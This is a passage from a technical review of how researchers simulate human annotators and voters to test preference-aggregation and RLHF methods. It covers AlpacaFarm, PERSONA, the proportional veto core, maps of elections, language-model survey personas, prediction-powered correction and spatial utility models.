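AlpacaFarm added random variability to its simulated annotators because a single GPT-4 prompt was too consistent. The prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%), but its repeated judgements differed from their own majority only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. When a model is trained on human feedback, optimising too hard for reward eventually makes its answers worse, because the reward model is an imperfect guide to what people like. With feedback from the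 single GPT-4 prompt, the answers kept improving, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, an advantage that human judgements did not support. A pool of 13 simulated annotators with 25% of judgements flipped at random reproduced the human pattern. The match is partly a product of tuning, since 25% was the lowest tested flip rate that produced the decline.

PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Best-of-1024 generates 1,024 answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Expert iteration trains the model on answers selected this way, and binary FeedME trains it on the answers that annotators preferred, with no reward model. The table gives the percentage of answers that beat Davinci003's, with a standard error of at most about 1.7 points.

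| Model | Preference training in the study | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | outside model | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | outside model | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | yes | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | yes | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | yes | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| LLaMA with 52,000 demonstrations | no | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| LLaMA with 10,000 demonstrations | no | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | yes | 36.6 | 37.9 |
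| Davinci001 | outside model | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, not fine-tuned | outside model | 11.3 | 6.5 |

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean identical order. They differ on only two pairs. People preferred the model trained on 10,000 demonstrations to the one trained on 52,000, and PPO to ChatGPT, while the simulated annotators preferred the reverse in both cases. Dubois and colleagues consider neither a major mistake, since they would not expect a 7B model to beat ChatGPT by much. They had also limited ChatGPT to short answers, and both people and simulated annotators tended to prefer long ones.

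In the second reversal, ChatGPT led PPO by almost 15 points in simulation but trailed it by 2 among people. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favour answers from the model that powers them, and ChatGPT powered four of the 13 annotators. This bias may explain some of the gap, and it is a reason for caution when a testbed compares methods whose answers come from different models.

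The correlation is also high partly because some of the comparisons are easy, such as GPT-4 against an untrained LLaMA. Without the four outside models, the correlation is 0.94 across six models, two of which used no preference feedback. Only four methods learned from preferences in both settings. They ranked in the same order in both, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

Simulation also estimated the benefit of PPO well. PPO gained 10.1 points over the starting model in simulation and 10.8 with people. Simulation was less accurate about the other methods. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation but 1.4 with people, and binary FeedME made no difference in simulation but lost 6.4 points with people. Sampling error could explain part of these discrepancies.

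Other results support the idea that a simulator can be good for choosing methods and bad for other purposes. The best setting for one of PPO's main parameters was ten times larger with human feedback than with simulated feedback. When people judged the PPO model trained on feedback from the noisy pool of simulated annotators, it won 43% of the time, slightly less than the model it started from. The PPO model trained on feedback from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%. The noisy pool better predicted how methods behave with human feedback, but it produced a worse model. Dubois and colleagues recommend using the pool to select a method, then using that method to train a model on real feedback.

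*EIBench* (2026) uses a harder task, ranking language models by how well they handle emotional conversations with simulated users. Its rankings had a Spearman correlation with a human ranking of 0.82 when one model acted as the simulator and 0.70 when another did. Most of the disagreement was over a few of the ranked models. People seemed to give more weight than the simulators did to whether a model spoke as a partner in the conversation or as an outside helper.

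None of this tests rules for resolving disagreement. PPO, best-of-1024 and expert iteration all use a reward model fitted to pooled choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, so they share an aggregation rule and differ in how they use its output. The random flips treat disagreement as error around one common preference. The human sample also contained less disagreement than usual, because Dubois and colleagues kept only crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time, and dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. This filtering is reasonable for an experiment on training methods, but it removes people whose disagreement an experiment on aggregation would need.

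### Building disagreement into the population

PERSONA was designed to supply that disagreement. Its 1,586 personas are based on the records of real respondents to the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Castricato and colleagues added personality traits in realistic proportions and used GPT-4 to fill in details such as lifestyle and to discard inconsistent profiles. One persona is a 72-year-old conservative Catholic nurse who was born in Missouri and collects vintage medical equipment.

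The prompts are 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 classed as likely to divide opinion. For each pairing of a persona with a question, GPT-4 wrote an answer without seeing the persona, then rewrote it to suit the persona's values. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time. Each persona has 200 such pairs of answers, for a total of 317,200.

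This procedure makes the personas differ, but each pair contains an answer written for one persona. The dataset therefore has no common set of options that all the personas have ranked, so researchers can't run a voting rule on it. To compare voting rules, they must first have the personas judge a shared set of options.

Castricato and colleagues checked GPT-4's role-playing against 80 people recruited online. Each person read one of 20 personas and answered ten questions as that persona would, and the researchers compared the majority answer with GPT-4's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Most values were between 0.6 and 0.8, which researchers usually call substantial agreement.

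This shows that people and GPT-4 draw similar conclusions from the same profile. But nobody in the study answered as themselves. If the participants and GPT-4 share a stereotype of elderly conservative nurses, they will agree with each other whether or not the stereotype is accurate. A check on realism would compare simulated choices with the choices of the people being simulated, as *PRISM-X* (2026) does.

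PersonalLLM, the testbed by Zollo and colleagues, simulates users with the weighted mixtures of ten reward models described earlier, rather than by role-playing. For each of 10,402 open-ended prompts, the researchers collected responses from eight strong language models, so that no response would be obviously bad and rankings would depend on taste. All ten reward models scored every response, so computing a new simulated user's ranking of the eight responses to each prompt takes only a little arithmetic.

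The resulting profiles are complete and varied. On about 60% of prompts, at least five of the eight responses were some user's favourite, compared with about 30% when a reward model judged on behalf of written personas. Disagreement was also greater on prompts with words such as "imagine" or "poem" than on those beginning with "who" or "when", as one would expect of people. But two mixture users disagree because the developers of ten reward models used different data and base models, so a minority in PersonalLLM need not correspond to any group in society. PersonalLLM is therefore a demanding test of whether a method can cope with varied tastes, but a poor basis for estimating how often real minorities lose out.

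### What a minority can veto

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) used the PERSONA profiles to compare voting rules for picking a statement that a divided group can accept. The Habermas machine, an AI mediator published in 2024, drafts such statements and chooses among them with Schulze's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The rule can therefore select a statement that a slim majority likes and everyone else detests.

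Chooi and colleagues propose a different standard, the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group that makes up 30% of voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same 70% of the statements to it (strictly, slightly more than 70%). In the notation of *k-Approval Veto* (2025), with n voters and m options, a group T blocks option c if there is a set S of options that everyone in T prefers to c and

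|T| / n > 1 − |S| / m

The core consists of the options that no group can block. The critical epsilon measures how far an option falls short of this standard:

critical epsilon of c = the largest value of |T| / n + |S| / m − 1 over all such groups and sets, or 0 if that is negative

A lower value is better, and an option in the core scores 0.

The example of five annotators on a line shows how the veto core differs from majority rule. Three of them rank A first, then B, then C, and the other two rank B first, then C, then A. These two are 40% of the voters and prefer two-thirds of the options to A, so they can block A even though it is the Condorcet winner. A's critical epsilon is 2/5 + 2/3 − 1, or about 0.07. Everyone prefers B to C, so C is also blocked, with a critical epsilon of 0.33. The core therefore contains only B, the Borda winner. If C moves far enough away for the two annotators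 to rank it last, they can no longer block A and the core contains both A and B, so the veto core, like the Borda count, depends on the losing options.

### Voting rules on persona rankings

The experiment covered six political topics, three chosen as more polarising (abortion, the Electoral College and healthcare) and three as less so. Chooi and colleagues ran ten replications per topic. In each, they drew 100 adult personas, and the model gpt-5-mini wrote one statement for each persona and then ranked all 100 statements as each persona would. The researchers gave the voting rules only random samples of 20 voters and 20 statements, then scored each rule's choice by its critical epsilon among all 100 voters and 100 statements.

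The figures in the table are average critical epsilons. Veto by consumption, the veto rule in the table, always picks a statement from the sample's veto core. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices. The last four rows are language-model rules, in which a GPT model writes a new statement.

| Rule | Abortion | Range over the other five topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000–0.0014 |
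| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0005–0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030–0.0040 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0050–0.0233 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0128–0.0460 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072–0.0108 |
| GPT, topic only | 0.0103 | 0.0045–0.0200 |
| GPT, topic and statements | 0.0055 | 0.0090–0.0238 |
| GPT, statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0025–0.0095 |
| GPT, topic and voter profiles | 0.0030 | 0.0040–0.0105 |

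The five voting rules ranked in the same order on all six topics, with the veto rule best and plurality worst. Plurality did worse than choosing a statement at random on every topic. Borda came second each time. Standard reward modelling approximates a Borda count, so replacing it with a majority-based rule such as Schulze's would give slightly worse results on this measure.

The differences are small in absolute terms. With 100 voters and 100 statements, the lowest critical epsilon above zero is 0.01, so averages of 0.003 or 0.004 mean that Schulze's rule usually picked a statement in the core (in 75% to 88% of samples, depending on the topic). This is probably partly because each persona was prompted to write a "bridging statement" that looks for common ground, so few of the options were likely to provoke a veto. Blunter statements might produce much larger differences between the rules.

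### Proofs for any voters, results for these personas

Some of Chooi and colleagues' conclusions hold for every population, with no assumption about how people form preferences. They prove that a simple procedure finds a statement with a low critical epsilon. The procedure draws a random set of statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter to strike out their least favourite of those left, until one remains. The number of statements and votes it needs grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the target critical epsilon, and does not depend on the size of the population. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no procedure can use substantially fewer in the worst case. These results are relative to the source of the statements, so if that source mostly produces extreme statements, the core will reflect that.

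The formula in the proof requires about 10,800 statements to achieve a critical epsilon of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, and it guarantees nothing for samples of 20. The veto rule's near-zero scores in the experiment are therefore an empirical finding about these personas and statements. It is less surprising that the rule ranked first, since the score measures the property the rule is designed to secure.

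The results for language-model rules depend most on the personas. When Chooi and colleagues drew all the voters from 255 conservative personas, a GPT model that knew only the topic wrote statements on abortion with an average critical epsilon of 0.28, compared with 0.02 for progressive personas. For the conservative voters, statements taken at random from outside the sample averaged 0.14. The model averaged 0.11 when it saw the voters' profiles, and the veto rule stayed near zero. The researchers had expected trouble with one-sided electorates, because developers train these models to suit the general population. But gpt-5-mini also simulated the voters, so the gap between conservative and progressive personas could partly reflect how it portrays conservatives.

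The way a model is asked for a ranking can distort the simulated voters' preferences, and an unnoticed distortion would affect any comparison of voting rules based on them. When Chooi and colleagues had gpt-5-mini score all 100 statements, its rankings often reversed the order in which the statements were presented, with correlations as strong as −0.99. They nearly removed the problem by having the model repeatedly pick its top ten and bottom ten instead.

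Real rankings also support the order of the standard voting rules found in the simulation. Chooi and colleagues ran the rules on rankings from Electoral Reform Society elections, Polish local elections, the Eurovision Song Contest and participants in the Habermas machine experiments. Borda again had the lowest critical epsilon of the standard rules and plurality the highest. These tests used all the voters and options, so they don't test the finding that a sample of 20 is enough.

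## The case for checking every generator against human data

Chooi and colleagues repeated part of their persona experiment on real ballots. Supporters of a third view want every simulation study to include such a check. In their view, no generator of preferences is valid in general, so researchers should state which claim the simulated voters must support, then compare them with people on whatever that claim depends on.

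Researchers in two fields separately concluded that generators should be checked against human data. Researchers in computational social choice, where computer scientists study voting, found that their favourite generators produce only a small part of the range of possible elections. Survey researchers found that language models can reproduce the average answer to a question and still get much else about the respondents wrong.

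### What election researchers simulate

*Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 163 papers with election experiments, published at three large AI conferences up to 2023. Of these, 130 used ranked ballots. About 62% of the 130 used only synthetic data, and 16% used only impartial culture. The table shows the most common generators, and a paper can use several.

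| Generator | How it produces rankings | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | Every ranking is equally likely | 54.6% |
| Mallows model | Rankings become less likely the more they differ from one central ranking | 28.5% |
| Euclidean (spatial) | Voters rank nearer candidates higher | 20% |
| Urn model | Each ranking drawn becomes more likely to come up again | 15.3% |
| Single-peaked | Candidates lie on an axis, and support falls on both sides of a voter's favourite | 9.2% |

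Boehmer and colleagues object to using impartial culture alone, but they would keep it. It has no parameters, so every paper that uses it uses the same distribution, which makes it a convenient baseline. Of the 25 spatial papers, 18 placed voters in two dimensions and 12 in one. The one-dimensional setting is a weakness, because it did worse than impartial culture in the comparison by Green-Armytage and colleagues.

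Researchers also choose the sizes of simulated elections by habit. Many papers use at most 30 candidates and 30 voters, often because the computation is hard. Papers on electing committees tend to use between 100 and 500 of each, and 100 candidates with 100 voters is especially popular. Chooi and colleagues use the same size, with 100 personas and 100 statements. Boehmer and colleagues call this range not particularly realistic, but useful for keeping computing times manageable.

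In feedback on chatbot answers, a few annotators face a great many possible responses. This more closely resembles the elections studied in another group of papers, where up to 50 voters rank an even larger number of candidates. Those papers use impartial culture even more than the rest and rarely use real data.

### Measuring the distance between elections

To say whether simulated elections resemble real ones, researchers need a measure of resemblance. Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing a Map of Elections*, define a distance between any two elections with the same number of candidates. They then draw each election as a point, so that similar elections lie close together. The calculation has three steps:

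1. For each candidate, list the share of voters who rank that candidate first, second, third and so on.
2. To compare a candidate in one election with a candidate in the other, find the cheapest way to turn one list into the other. Moving a share s of the voters by k positions costs s × k.
3. Pair up the candidates of the two elections so that the total cost is as low as possible. That total is the distance.

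The third step ignores the candidates' names, so a council election in Glasgow can be compared with a simulated one.

In the example of five annotators on a line, when response C is at 3, three annotators rank A first and two rank it last, so A's list is (0.6, 0, 0.4). When C is at 3.3, those two rank A second, and the list becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0). A moves up one position on two of the five ballots, which adds 0.4 to the distance. C drops one position on the same two ballots, which adds another 0.4, and B's list stays the same. No other pairing gives a smaller total, so the distance is 0.8. With m candidates, the largest possible distance is (m² − 1)/3, which is 2.67 here, so the two versions are 0.3 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

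Four artificial elections serve as reference points:

- *Identity*: all voters have the same ranking.
- *Uniformity*: every ranking is equally common.
- *Stratification*: voters agree on which half of the candidates is better, and on nothing else.
- *Antagonism*: half of the voters have one ranking and the other half have its reverse.

Identity and uniformity are at a distance of 1, the largest possible between two elections. With many candidates, antagonism is 0.5 from uniformity and 0.75 from identity, while stratification is 0.75 from uniformity and 0.5 from identity.

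### Where generators and real elections fall

Szufa and colleagues mapped 480 synthetic elections, each with 100 candidates and 100 voters. Impartial culture elections occupy only a small area near uniformity, so experiments that rely on them cover a tiny part of the possible range. Mallows and urn elections form two paths from uniformity to identity, and the model's parameter determines each election's position along its path.

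Spatial elections differ in structure depending on how the researcher draws the points that represent voters and candidates. When the points are spread evenly through a square or a higher-dimensional cube, the elections are similar enough to form one large group, while the one-dimensional version is noticeably different. When the points lie on the surface of a sphere, the elections closely resemble those generated by impartial culture. "Spatial voters" is therefore too broad a category to call realistic or unrealistic as a whole.

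Szufa and colleagues drew 165 real elections, each with 10 candidates and 100 ballots, from eleven sources, including council elections in Glasgow and Aspen, Irish parliamentary constituencies, cycling races and a survey about sushi. The political elections lie close together, near the Mallows trail and the high-dimensional cubes. All the real elections except some of the sports data are closer to uniformity than to identity, and hardly any are near antagonism.

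Many of the original ballots were incomplete, and the researchers filled the gaps by copying from voters with the same top choices where they could. This can affect the result. A survey on cities came out close to impartial culture partly because respondents had ranked only six cities and the procedure completed the rest at random.

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, in *Expected Frequency Matrices of Elections* (2022), matched each of these 165 elections to the closest model from three families. The average distance to the best match was 0.14. Some distance is unavoidable, because even an election drawn from impartial culture is on average 0.09 from its own model's expected result. The Mallows model was the best match for all but twenty elections. A few elections matched no model well, including a figure skating competition at least 0.32 from every model.

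For researchers who want realistic ballots of no particular kind, the guide recommends generators that fall between identity, uniformity and the spatial models with two or more dimensions, such as Mallows voters and a five-dimensional cube. This offers qualified support for the defenders of spatial voters, including for elections with ten candidates, where Plassmann and Tideman had no calibration.

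### What the distance leaves out

Two elections can sit at the same point on the map but differ in ways that affect a voting rule. Suppose five voters rank the candidates ABC, ACB, BAC, CAB and CBA. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A is the Condorcet winner. In a second election, two voters rank them ABC, two CAB and one BCA. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no Condorcet winner.

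In both elections, A is first on two ballots, second on two and last on one. The position counts for B and C also match across the two elections, so the distance is zero. Borda and plurality depend only on these counts, so they give each candidate the same score in both elections. Copeland's rule elects A in the first but produces a three-way tie in the second. Passing this test is therefore better evidence that a generator predicts Borda's behaviour than that it predicts Copeland's.

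Szufa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and would have preferred a stricter distance, which treats two elections as identical only if renaming the candidates and reordering the voters turns one into the other. But with strict distances, a map of elections with just 10 candidates and 50 voters took several weeks to compute on a cluster. On one varied set of elections, the faster distance they used had a correlation of 0.745 with the strict one.

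The easier-to-compute distance also does not capture which candidates appear together on a ballot. In New York's mayoral primary, the most striking pattern was that Mamdani's supporters also ranked Lander. A Mallows election, which has a single central ranking and no blocs, could lie close to that primary on the map without reproducing this pattern.

Two generators that are close together on the map can still rank methods differently. Szufa and colleagues compared two shortcuts for the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which picks a committee so that each voter has a representative they rank highly. One shortcut adds members one at a time, and the other starts with all the candidates and removes them one by one. With voters in a five-dimensional cube, voters' dissatisfaction was on average 15.0% above the lowest possible with the adding method and 13.5% with the removing method. In a ten-dimensional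 cube the order reversed, with figures of 4.8% and 10.1%. These are two ways to approximate one rule rather than two aggregation rules, and each average covers only about twenty elections. Even so, a researcher who chose a generator for its place on the map could have recommended either shortcut.

### Thousands of real rankings

Researchers can avoid generators by running voting rules on real data. Before 2023, the main public library of such data, PrefLib, held 701 elections, most with few candidates or incomplete ballots. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2023) added 7,582 more. Few of these record people's opinions. In one dataset, each lap of a Formula 1 race is a voter that ranks the drivers by lap time. In others, the voters are days in the Spotify charts, or indicators that rank cities by quality of life. From each of twelve datasets,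 Boehmer and Schaar drew 500 elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters.

A Condorcet winner existed in 86% of these elections. Pairs of rules chose the same winner between 74% and 96% of the time, with Borda and plurality agreeing least often and instant runoff and a two-round version of plurality agreeing most often. This agreement came largely from the Condorcet winners, which all the rules tend to elect. In elections without one, agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for every pair except the two runoff rules, which still agreed 82% of the time.

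The rules agreed much less on the order of all 15 candidates. Only the rankings from Borda, Copeland and Kemeny had an average correlation above 0.5 with one another. The full order is often more relevant to alignment than the winner, because a reward model has to score every response the language model might produce.

Borda elected the Condorcet winner more often than plurality under every generator in the earlier comparison. But in Boehmer and Schaar's collection, both did so 88% of the time, compared with 94% for instant runoff. Borda's lowest rate was 77%, on the Formula 1 data, and plurality's was 46%, on the city rankings, so which of the two does better depends on which rankings a researcher collects.

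Boehmer and Schaar admit that some readers will see the lack of human opinions as a drawback, and for alignment it is a serious one. Lap times are weak evidence of how people disagree over chatbot answers. The collection is better suited to testing whether a conclusion about voting rules holds for ballots that theorists did not design. Boehmer and Schaar conclude that all rules give much the same result only when there is a Condorcet winner or when voters far outnumber candidates. We cannot safely assume either condition when a few annotators judge many responses.

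### Language models that get the average right

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) tested simulated respondents on feeling thermometers, the ratings from 0 to 100 that Green-Armytage and colleagues used as utilities. ChatGPT adopted personas and rated 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, but the simulated ratings varied less than the real ones.

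Regression coefficients, which describe how a rating changes with a characteristic such as party or age, also often differed significantly from those from human data. Small changes in the prompt's wording altered the distribution of answers, and the same prompt produced significantly different results over three months.

For a study of aggregation, too little variation in simulated ratings can be worse than a wrong average, because it can make almost any rule appear to treat minorities well. Suppose people's ratings of a proposal follow a normal curve with an average of 55 and a standard deviation of 25. About 27% of people then rate it below 40. In a simulation with the same average but a standard deviation of 10, only about 7% do. Under the proportional veto that Chooi and colleagues studied, a group of 27% can block a statement if its members all prefer the same 73% or so of the alternatives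 to it. A group of 7% would all have to prefer the same 93% or so.

Wrong regression coefficients misrepresent which groups disagree, so a method that learns from demographic groups may find differences between simulated groups that don't exist between real ones, or miss differences that do. A simulator's overall spread doesn't show whether its errors are larger for some groups than for others.

### Personas with invented detail

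An obvious remedy for bland simulated respondents is to give the model more information about each person. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens when a language model invents that information. They created about a million personas at four levels of detail:

- age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data with no language model involved;
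- the same, plus model-written facts such as income, education and occupation;
- the same again, plus model-written political views and leisure interests;
- a free-form description that the model wrote from the census details.

Li and colleagues then had language models vote as these personas in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections. The personas with only census data came closest to the real results. The more of a persona the model had written, the further left the simulated electorate moved. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the free-form descriptions and cast the votes for 2024, the Democratic candidate won every state. The drift also appeared for 2016 and 2020, although those results were probably in the models' training data.

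The pattern held across the six open models in the study, even when one model wrote the personas and another voted. On other topics, more detailed personas were more likely to choose an environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to those questions, so these examples show that invented detail changes simulated preferences, but not that it makes them less accurate.

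This result is directly relevant to PERSONA, because Li and colleagues modelled their intermediate personas on the way GPT-4 filled in PERSONA's profiles, and therefore also to the voting experiment by Chooi and colleagues. A leftward drift would not necessarily change the ranking of their voting rules, since the ranking was the same on all six topics. It would be a bigger problem for any estimate of how often conservative voters can block a statement.

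Detail taken from real people seems to cause much less of a problem. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The model matched their answers to a major social survey 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Li and colleagues' longer profiles are therefore more likely to have failed because the details were invented than because there were more of them.

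The models in these studies are old. ChatGPT has changed greatly since Bisbee and colleagues tested it in 2023, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. The 2026 study by Hung and colleagues found a similar pattern, but it also used older models. Current models may well do better. The argument for checking applies whatever the error rate, because researchers who switch to a new model can only learn how much the errors have changed by comparing the new model with people again.

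Researchers often leave out the information needed to compare a generator with human data. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas with language models. In 43% of them, the target was an undefined "general population", and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. Without a defined population, nobody can tell which people the personas should be compared with.

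The review also found that 60% of the studies used artificial interactions, such as telling a model outright that a person is politically liberal. This matters less for a testbed, because the profile is an instruction to the simulator and doesn't have to resemble what a user would type. The review covered persona research in general, much of it about personalised or consistent dialogue, and included only papers from selected AI venues with "persona" in the title or abstract, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how many alignment testbeds are unsound.

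### Correcting a simulated share

A comparison with people can do more than expose an error. If people and the simulator judge some of the same items, a researcher can measure the simulator's average error on those items and subtract it from the full result:

corrected share = simulated share over all items + mean of (human − simulated) over paired items

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the general theory in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

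Suppose that a developer wants to know how often people prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one. A simulator judges 10,000 pairs of answers and prefers the cautious one in 62% of them. People judge 400 of these pairs and prefer the cautious answer in 55%, while the simulator prefers it in 63% of the same 400. The simulator's figure is therefore 8 points too high on the paired items, and the corrected share is

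62% + (55% − 63%) = 54%

This is one point below the human figure. The simulator favoured the cautious answer slightly more often on the 400 pairs than on the full set, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly more pairs with an appealing cautious answer.

The correction works even if the simulator is badly biased, but it does rest on several assumptions:

- The 400 pairs are a random sample of all the pairs. If people judged only the easy ones, the measured error may not apply to the rest.
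- The people who judge them represent the population of interest. The method corrects the simulator towards whoever took part.
- The simulator works in the same way throughout, with the same model and prompt. If the researcher adjusted the prompt until it matched these 400 judgements, the measured error will be too small.
- The judgements are close to independent. Four hundred judgements from ten people contain less information about a population than 400 from different people.

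Even when all of this holds, the correction validates only the average share. It doesn't show which simulated ballots were wrong, and a voting rule works on the ballots themselves. An average share of 54% could mean that people are split on every pair, or that they all favour caution on 54% of the pairs and bluntness on the rest. Those two populations pose very different problems for an aggregation method. In the five-annotator example, 60% preferred A to B in both versions, but moving C in the rankings changed the Borda winner.

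A researcher could separately correct the simulated preference share for each pair of responses, and Borda and Copeland could run on the corrected shares alone. But eight responses to one prompt make 28 pairs, each of which needs its own human sample, and a small remaining error can reverse any majority close to 50%. Instant runoff and the veto core need complete rankings, which corrected shares don't supply.

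To validate a ranking of methods, the researcher has to correct the estimated difference in their performance. The same formula works, but each paired item is now an entire comparison. To compare two voting rules, the researcher has a human electorate and a simulated one vote on the same options, then runs both rules on each set of votes. To compare two training methods, the researcher uses each to train models on human feedback and on simulated feedback, then has people judge the results, as AlpacaFarm (Dubois et al.) did. Four hundred paired judgements might supply only a handful of these items.

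### What the checks cost

Defenders of simulated annotators can reply that constant human checks remove much of the saving that made simulation attractive. They are right when the simulator adds little precision to the human data. In the example above, 400 human judgements alone give an estimate of 55% with a standard error of about 2.5 points. How much the simulator reduces that error depends on how often it makes the same choice as the person on the same pair.

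| Simulator agrees with the person | Standard error of corrected share | Human judgements that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 points | about 990 |
| 80% | 2.2 points | about 510 |
| 75% | 2.5 points | about 405 |
| 65% | 2.9 points | about 290 |

At 90% agreement, the simulator more than doubles the effective size of the human sample. At 75% it adds almost nothing, and at 65% the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human data alone. A refined version of the method avoids that loss by giving a poor simulator less weight, but at 65% agreement the 400 human judgements would still give only the precision of about 435.

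The last row is realistic because it matches the GPT-4 prompt in AlpacaFarm. Another crowdworker did barely better there, so the limit comes from both the unpredictability of individual judgements and the quality of the model.

At AlpacaFarm's 2023 prices, 400 human judgements cost about $120 and 10,000 simulated ones about $60. If the simulator agrees with humans 90% of the time, spending this $180 on both gives the precision of nearly $300 worth of human judgements. At 65% agreement, the precision falls to about $130 worth, and the developer would do better to spend all the money on human judgements.

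This calculation covers only one share. Each new simulator, population or kind of prompt needs a new human sample, and validating a ranking of methods costs much more than validating a share. The reply is therefore strongest for comparisons of many training methods, where researchers are most tempted to use simulation.

The objection that human data costs too much is weaker for voting rules, because researchers can reuse the data. Once people have ranked a set of options, anyone can run a new rule on the old ballots, as Chooi and colleagues did. Old data helps less with a new training method, because nobody has yet judged the answers that the resulting model gives.

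## Whether preferences over AI responses have a spatial structure

Most citizens vote for the candidate whose position they see as closer to their own, though the evidence for this concerns a few well-known candidates. A spatial testbed for alignment assumes that people likewise judge chatbot responses by distance from their ideal response. Researchers have fitted this model and similar ones to feedback on AI output. The models recover simulated preferences well, but on data from real annotators they have mostly found only the preferences that people share.

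### Three forms of utility

Let x be a response's position in a space of features, p a person's ideal point and w a person's weights on the features. The three main candidates are

distance: utility = −|x − p|²

linear: utility = w · x

shared quality plus distance: utility = q(x) − |x − p|²

Here |x − p| is the distance between x and p, w · x is the scalar product, and q(x) is a quality that everyone values, like valence in elections.

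Suppose three answers to a question are one, two and four paragraphs long. In the first and third rows below, the user's ideal length is two paragraphs. In the second, the user prefers longer answers. In the third, it is also the case that only the longest answer is correct, and everyone values correctness at 5 points.

| Form | Utility of the 1-, 2- and 4-paragraph answers | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
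| Distance | −1, 0, −4 | 2, 1, 4 |
| Linear | 1, 2, 4 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Shared quality plus distance | −1, 0, 1 | 4, 2, 1 |

The last two users give the same ranking for different reasons, so a single ranking can't identify the form of their preferences, but rankings from many people can. With one feature, nobody with a linear score ranks the middle answer first, whereas if only distance matters, everyone whose ideal length is between 1.5 and 3 paragraphs ranks it first. Adding the bonus for correctness narrows that range to between 1.5 and 1.75 paragraphs.

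The forms have more in common than this suggests. Expanding the square gives

−|x − p|² = 2p · x − |x|² − |p|²

The last term is the same for every response, so it never affects a choice. The other terms are a linear score that varies from person to person and a penalty, −|x|², that is the same for everyone. Adding q(x) changes only the shared part, so in all three forms people differ only in their linear scores. A method designed to detect linear differences between users should therefore also detect differences in their ideal points, provided it is applied in the right space.

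The assumed form of people's utility strongly affects which response is best for the group. If each person's utility falls with the squared distance between a response and their ideal point, average utility is highest at the average ideal point, so a moderate response is best. If utility is instead linear in a response's features, average utility is also linear, and the best response is always at an extreme. For example, if people like detail even slightly on average, the most detailed response wins. Assuming distance-based utility therefore gives compromise responses an advantage from the start.

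Each form also limits which rankings can occur. Eight responses, the number per prompt in PersonalLLM, have 40,320 possible rankings. In two dimensions, linear scores can produce at most 56 of them and distances at most 351, with or without shared quality. With seven dimensions, either form can produce them all. Language models represent a text by an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers, so neither form rules out any ranking of eight responses there. The models make testable predictions only because they keep each person's weights or ideal point the same across prompts, so researchers test them on choices not used to fit them.

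### Ideal points in an embedding space

*PAL* fits ideal points to feedback directly. A small neural network, f, turns the embedding of a prompt and response into a position in a new space, where distances should match people's judgements:

reward of response y to user i = −|f(prompt, y) − f(aᵢ)|²

The user's ideal point, aᵢ, is a weighted average of K prototype points that all users share:

aᵢ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

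The weights are positive or zero and add up to one. For a new user, the method keeps f and the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights, which takes few comparisons. A second version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and measures closeness by angle.

With one prototype (K = 1), the distance formula places almost no restriction on preferences. The network can put each response at whatever distance from the ideal point matches its reward, so the formula can fit any reward function with an upper limit. A good fit with K = 1 is therefore no evidence that people judge by distance. If several ideal points in the same space predicted people's choices better than one, that would be evidence for a spatial structure.

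Preferences do have a spatial structure in invented populations. Using several prototypes raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points on simulated users whose ideal points lay in a 16-dimensional space. In another test, simulated people interested in art, mathematics or some other subject agreed or disagreed with statements about it. Accuracy approached 100% once the number of prototypes reached the true number of groups. A third test began with human choices between AI-generated images. The researchers added colour filters to the images and gave two groups opposite tastes in colour. The second version of the method predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model.

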